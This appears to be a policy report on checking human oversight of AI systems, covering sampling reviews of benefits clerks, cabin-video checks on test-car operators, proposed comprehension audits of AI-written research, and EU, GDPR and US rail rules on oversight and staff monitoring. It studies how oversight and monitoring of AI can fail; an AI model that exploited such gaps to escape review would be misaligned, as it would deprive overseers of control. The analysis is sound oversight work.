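If a clerk fails on 10% of claims, reviewers who check 20 of the clerk's decisions and recognise every failure have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the chance is 81%. But they would also find at least one failure by most clerks who fail on 5% of claims, so a single failure is weak evidence that one clerk is worse than another. Three failures in 20 are a better reason to look closer. The employer could then review 50 more of that clerk's decisions before deciding whether anything is wrong.

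The programme is slow to find failures because each failure has only a 2% chance of review. On average, a clerk will make about 50 before reviewers find one, which takes two weeks for a clerk who fails on 10% of claims. The EDPS raises a similar objection to checking an AI system's decisions by sampling, since the harm may already have happened and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error.

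The sample also reveals very little about small groups of claimants. If 1% of claims involve foreign income documents, the office decides 50 such claims a week and reviewers see about one. Clerks could mishandle these claims for months before anyone noticed a pattern. The employer can draw extra claims from this group, as long as it gives each one less weight when it estimates the office's overall failure rate.

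The largest gap is in checking how clerks handle rare dangers. Suppose the software makes one seriously harmful recommendation in 2,000. In a 50-week year the office would receive 125 of these, and the random sample would contain two or three. Planting one test case per clerk per week would add 1,000 cases a year and take the clerks about three hours a week in total. The 260 test cases planted over 13 weeks would be enough to estimate the office's catch rate to within about six percentage points, but 13 cases per clerk are too few to rank individuals.

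Writing the cases takes work too. If the employer retires each case after five uses, it needs 200 new ones a year. An office that can't write that many could plant cases for one month in every quarter, without telling the clerks which month.

### What changes for a test car

A clerk's lapse usually affects one claim, but a safety operator who looks away for five seconds can kill someone. The company therefore can't wait two weeks for a review to find the problem. It needs live gaze alerts and perhaps a second person in the car, with retrospective review as a check on both.

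Suppose 20 operators each drive five shifts a week, must watch the road and keep phones out of reach, and are recorded on cabin video. A reviewer can watch five random 30-second clips from every shift in just over four hours a week, so the company can check every shift. An operator who uses a phone for 10% of the driving time has about a 41% chance of doing so in at least one of a shift's five sampled clips, and a 93% chance over a week. For an operator who uses it 1% of the time, the chance is only 5% per shift. A camera that films the console and the operator's lap would improve the odds of detection, because a phone there might otherwise stay out of view.

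An operator who was clearly using a phone should come off the road immediately, because a second lapse could be fatal before coaching takes effect. A drowsy operator should also stop driving, but the remedy is more likely to be a different shift pattern than a penalty. Reviewers should record each lapse that the live alert missed.

### Comprehension audits for AI research

An approval log is weak evidence of whether engineers understand the AI-written research they answer for, so they need a different kind of review. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of work.

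Each review covers one "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to the way a company trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it. The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code and documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's, but neither commitment covers testing what staff understand.

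Auditors would choose contributions that are important or new, or that show signs of weak human review, and would pick some at random to track trends. They would study the code, results and records of decisions, and tell the team about the audit only when they were ready to schedule a meeting, too late for the team to make up for gaps in its understanding. The meeting would have a deadline, but Bodkin and colleagues do not specify the number of days. If the team missed the deadline, its work would face the same restrictions as work that had failed an audit until the team met the auditors.

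The meeting would last up to about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one person present would have to explain each important aspect of the work. The auditors would expect staff to know the design, the code's behaviour and the process thoroughly, and to know the findings well. They would not ask anyone to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. Staff would also have to say when an answer relied on something they had learned after finishing the work.

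Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the questioning with an invented case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that scores experimental versions of a model and promotes the best one for others to use. The team leader tells the auditor that the ranking excludes any run that stopped early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore be promoted, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although it had described the overall design well.

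In a second invented case, an engineer cannot explain an odd test result and has not investigated it properly. But the engineer can describe what the team did and what it still does not know. The team passes, with recommendations, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not how well they did it.

A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company could not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team showed that it had corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its right to release and have to withdraw affected releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in force during the appeal.

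Individuals would face no discipline for a failed audit, and it could not count against them in a performance review. The audits would still have some deterrent effect, because the whole team would want to avoid a halted release. However, auditors might hesitate to fail anyone because halting a release is so disruptive.

### The evidence for comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data on review in open-source projects. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, and compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests traceably involved AI, and the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code.

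About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a review from another person, much as in 2024. The rate for those with AI use was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. The clearest fall was among 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. Reviewers looked at about half of such accounts' work in early 2024, but eventually at less than 30%. In a fixed set of active projects, the rate fell less, to about 40%. The researchers defined these accounts by volume and did not establish how much AI they used.

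Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate for code with detected AI use, and to 46% for other code. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention. Reviewers could instead be writing as many comments as before while the amount of code has nearly tripled, which would cut the rate to about 35%. Each line would still get less scrutiny, but the likely cause would be overload rather than carelessness. The data come from public projects and do not measure what anyone understood, so they show why an audit might be useful but not that it would work.

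The audits are untested. Bodkin and colleagues say their grading rules are immature and propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, with no power to halt releases. The pilot would take about 150 hours of staff time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time. Each audit would take roughly 45 auditor hours, compared with six minutes for each review in the benefits office, so the method makes sense only for work with very high stakes.

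One of the pilot's success criteria, that two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time, needs changing. Bodkin and colleagues expect serious failures to be rare, and if each auditor marked a random 5% of topics as deficient, they would still agree on about 90%. The pilot should also report a measure of agreement that allows for chance, such as kappa, and include some teams known to understand their work poorly. Without such teams, a run of passes could mean either that staff understood their work or that the auditors failed to notice when they didn't.

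### Objections to the audits

The most fundamental objection is that AI systems could review AI-written research better than people can. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that the software used to control AI agents is itself code that somebody needs to understand. This is a good reason to keep people involved for now, but it does not show that a person who can explain a system will notice the flaws that AI reviewers miss, which the audits would need to achieve. A company could test this by planting flaws in several contributions and comparing what well-informed and poorly informed teams find.

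Auditors may also be too lenient, because there are only a few leading AI companies and the organisations that audit them depend on their cooperation and sometimes their money. Bodkin and colleagues consider it a strong remedy to make audits mandatory and not let companies choose their auditors. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat supports this view, though measuring a chimney's emissions is much easier than measuring understanding.

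Staff could cram for an audit, or companies could blame engineers for systems that nobody had time to understand. The short notice and follow-up questions should limit cramming, and auditors could look for notes from when the team made its decisions. To prevent scapegoating, the proposal makes understanding a shared responsibility and protects individuals from punishment. That protection would be hard to enforce, because a manager can hold a missed release date against someone without mentioning it in a performance review.

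Competition could weaken the audits over time, because each company worries that a rival will release first. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a legal mandate would be the strongest protection.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (2024 text, reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

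Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system operates and keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

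Neither article, in its 2024 wording, explicitly requires an employer to review its operators' past conduct. The logs kept to comply with the Act may not be enough for such a review, because they do not have to show whether the clerk opened the income records.

Deployers have more time to prepare than they expected, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to delay its high-risk duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay is partly meant to allow time for technical standards. A separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI already applies.

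Until the standards appear, it is unclear what will count as proof of effective oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns deployers not to rely on an organisational chart. They should be able to show who the overseer is, what that person is allowed to decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

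Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a clerk has received training on automation bias and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a clerk who approves everything unread could pass. An auditor could also watch people oversee the system for a while and measure whether they detect errors and correctly override them. This measures oversight directly, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another office. They suggest combining the two, for example by testing people when a checklist gives no clear answer. They did not test this in an experiment, so their paper does not show which combination works.

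The programme for the benefits office would supply some of this second kind of evidence from ordinary work. A record of how many planted errors the clerks caught is far better evidence of oversight than a training certificate. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the machine, though it does not present its advice as an interpretation of the law. It cites an audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the system was wrong.

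### Limits on monitoring staff

A record that is good enough to judge an operator is also personal data about that operator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for collecting such data, to collect only what that purpose requires, and to delete the data once they are no longer needed for it. Consent rarely provides a legal basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The employer usually has to justify the monitoring on other grounds and show that a less intrusive method would not work. Systematic monitoring of staff will often require a formal assessment of the risks to their privacy. National employment law may add further conditions, such as an agreement with a works council.

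For the benefits office, this favours logging which documents a clerk opened over recording the whole screen. The employer should limit access to reviewers, and should not later use the records to measure toilet breaks. It also has to reconcile deleting records with the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. One solution is to keep the system's logs for the required period but delete more intrusive records, such as video, once the time for selecting them for review and for any appeal has passed.

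Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This can include an AI tool that evaluates operators, as well as the system the operators supervise. The GDPR separately restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rely solely on automated processing, so an employer would take a legal risk by dismissing a clerk because an AI reader had flagged some approvals.

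Using cameras to infer an operator's state of mind also raises a legal problem. Langer and colleagues point out that the AI Act prohibits systems from inferring emotions in some settings but allows them to infer physical states such as fatigue. The two are hard to separate, because fatigue can be a symptom of depression. An employer takes less legal risk by measuring whether a driver's eyes are on the road than by trying to infer whether the driver is bored.

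### Recordings in train cabs

US rail law covers employers' use of recordings to check staff. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains* (2023) requires cameras facing into and out of the lead locomotive of passenger trains. Railroads have until October 2027, four years after the rule's publication, to comply (Department of Transportation, 2023). In a statement on the rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2023) said passenger railroads could use the recordings to test whether crews follow operating rules.

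A passenger railroad that uses camera recordings to test staff must select them at random by neutral criteria, and managers may not choose whom to test. The test must take place within 72 hours of the end of the shift. Neither requirement applies to freight railroads, which do not have to install the cameras. The 72-hour limit also does not apply to investigations of accidents, crimes or breaches of federal rail safety law.

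These rules protect crews from managers searching months of video for a reason to punish someone. They also rule out some of the methods in this report's earlier examples. A passenger railroad could not wait until the end of the month to draw shifts for ordinary tests, or examine a driver's previous 20 shifts after finding a breach of a company rule. It would have to draw shifts at least every three days and rely more on a steady check rate. Employers elsewhere could adopt a similar limit to reassure staff, but they would lose some of the deterrent effect of being able to look back.

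### When to use something else

Retrospective review is the wrong main safeguard when harm is fast and irreversible. In the benefits office, about 50 failures occur before reviewers find one, which may be acceptable if the employer can repay the claimants. That many failures would not be acceptable for drug doses or commands that erase a customer's only copy of its data. An employer can sometimes solve this by making the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Otherwise, it needs a safeguard that works before the action takes effect, such as an automatic limit or a second approval.

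Article 14 takes this approach to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border control. The EDPS distinguishes two kinds of second approval. Either one person checks another's decision, or two people decide without seeing each other's answers. Independent decisions cost more but should suit urgent, dangerous cases better, for the same reason that blind reviews find more errors.

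Review is also unsuitable when nobody could do the supervisor's job properly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, and then ask a person to check the machine. She concluded that the person has "an impossible task" if the machine works too fast or too intricately to follow. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

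Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices in Poland used software that sorted job seekers into three groups. According to the EDPS, staff could formally overrule the software, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials processed automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Reviewing those officials' decisions would have uncovered many lapses, but most of the fixes would have had to come from the people who set the targets.

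An employer can test whether a task is possible before reviewing anyone. It can give experienced, rested people the normal workload, tell them that some cases contain errors, and count how many errors they catch. If these people miss most of the errors, ordinary operators will do no better under threat of a review. The employer could then give operators fewer cases, split long periods of monitoring into short ones, or let software block the most dangerous actions. If none of these changes raises the catch rate enough, the employer should not use the AI system for decisions that are safe only if somebody catches its mistakes.
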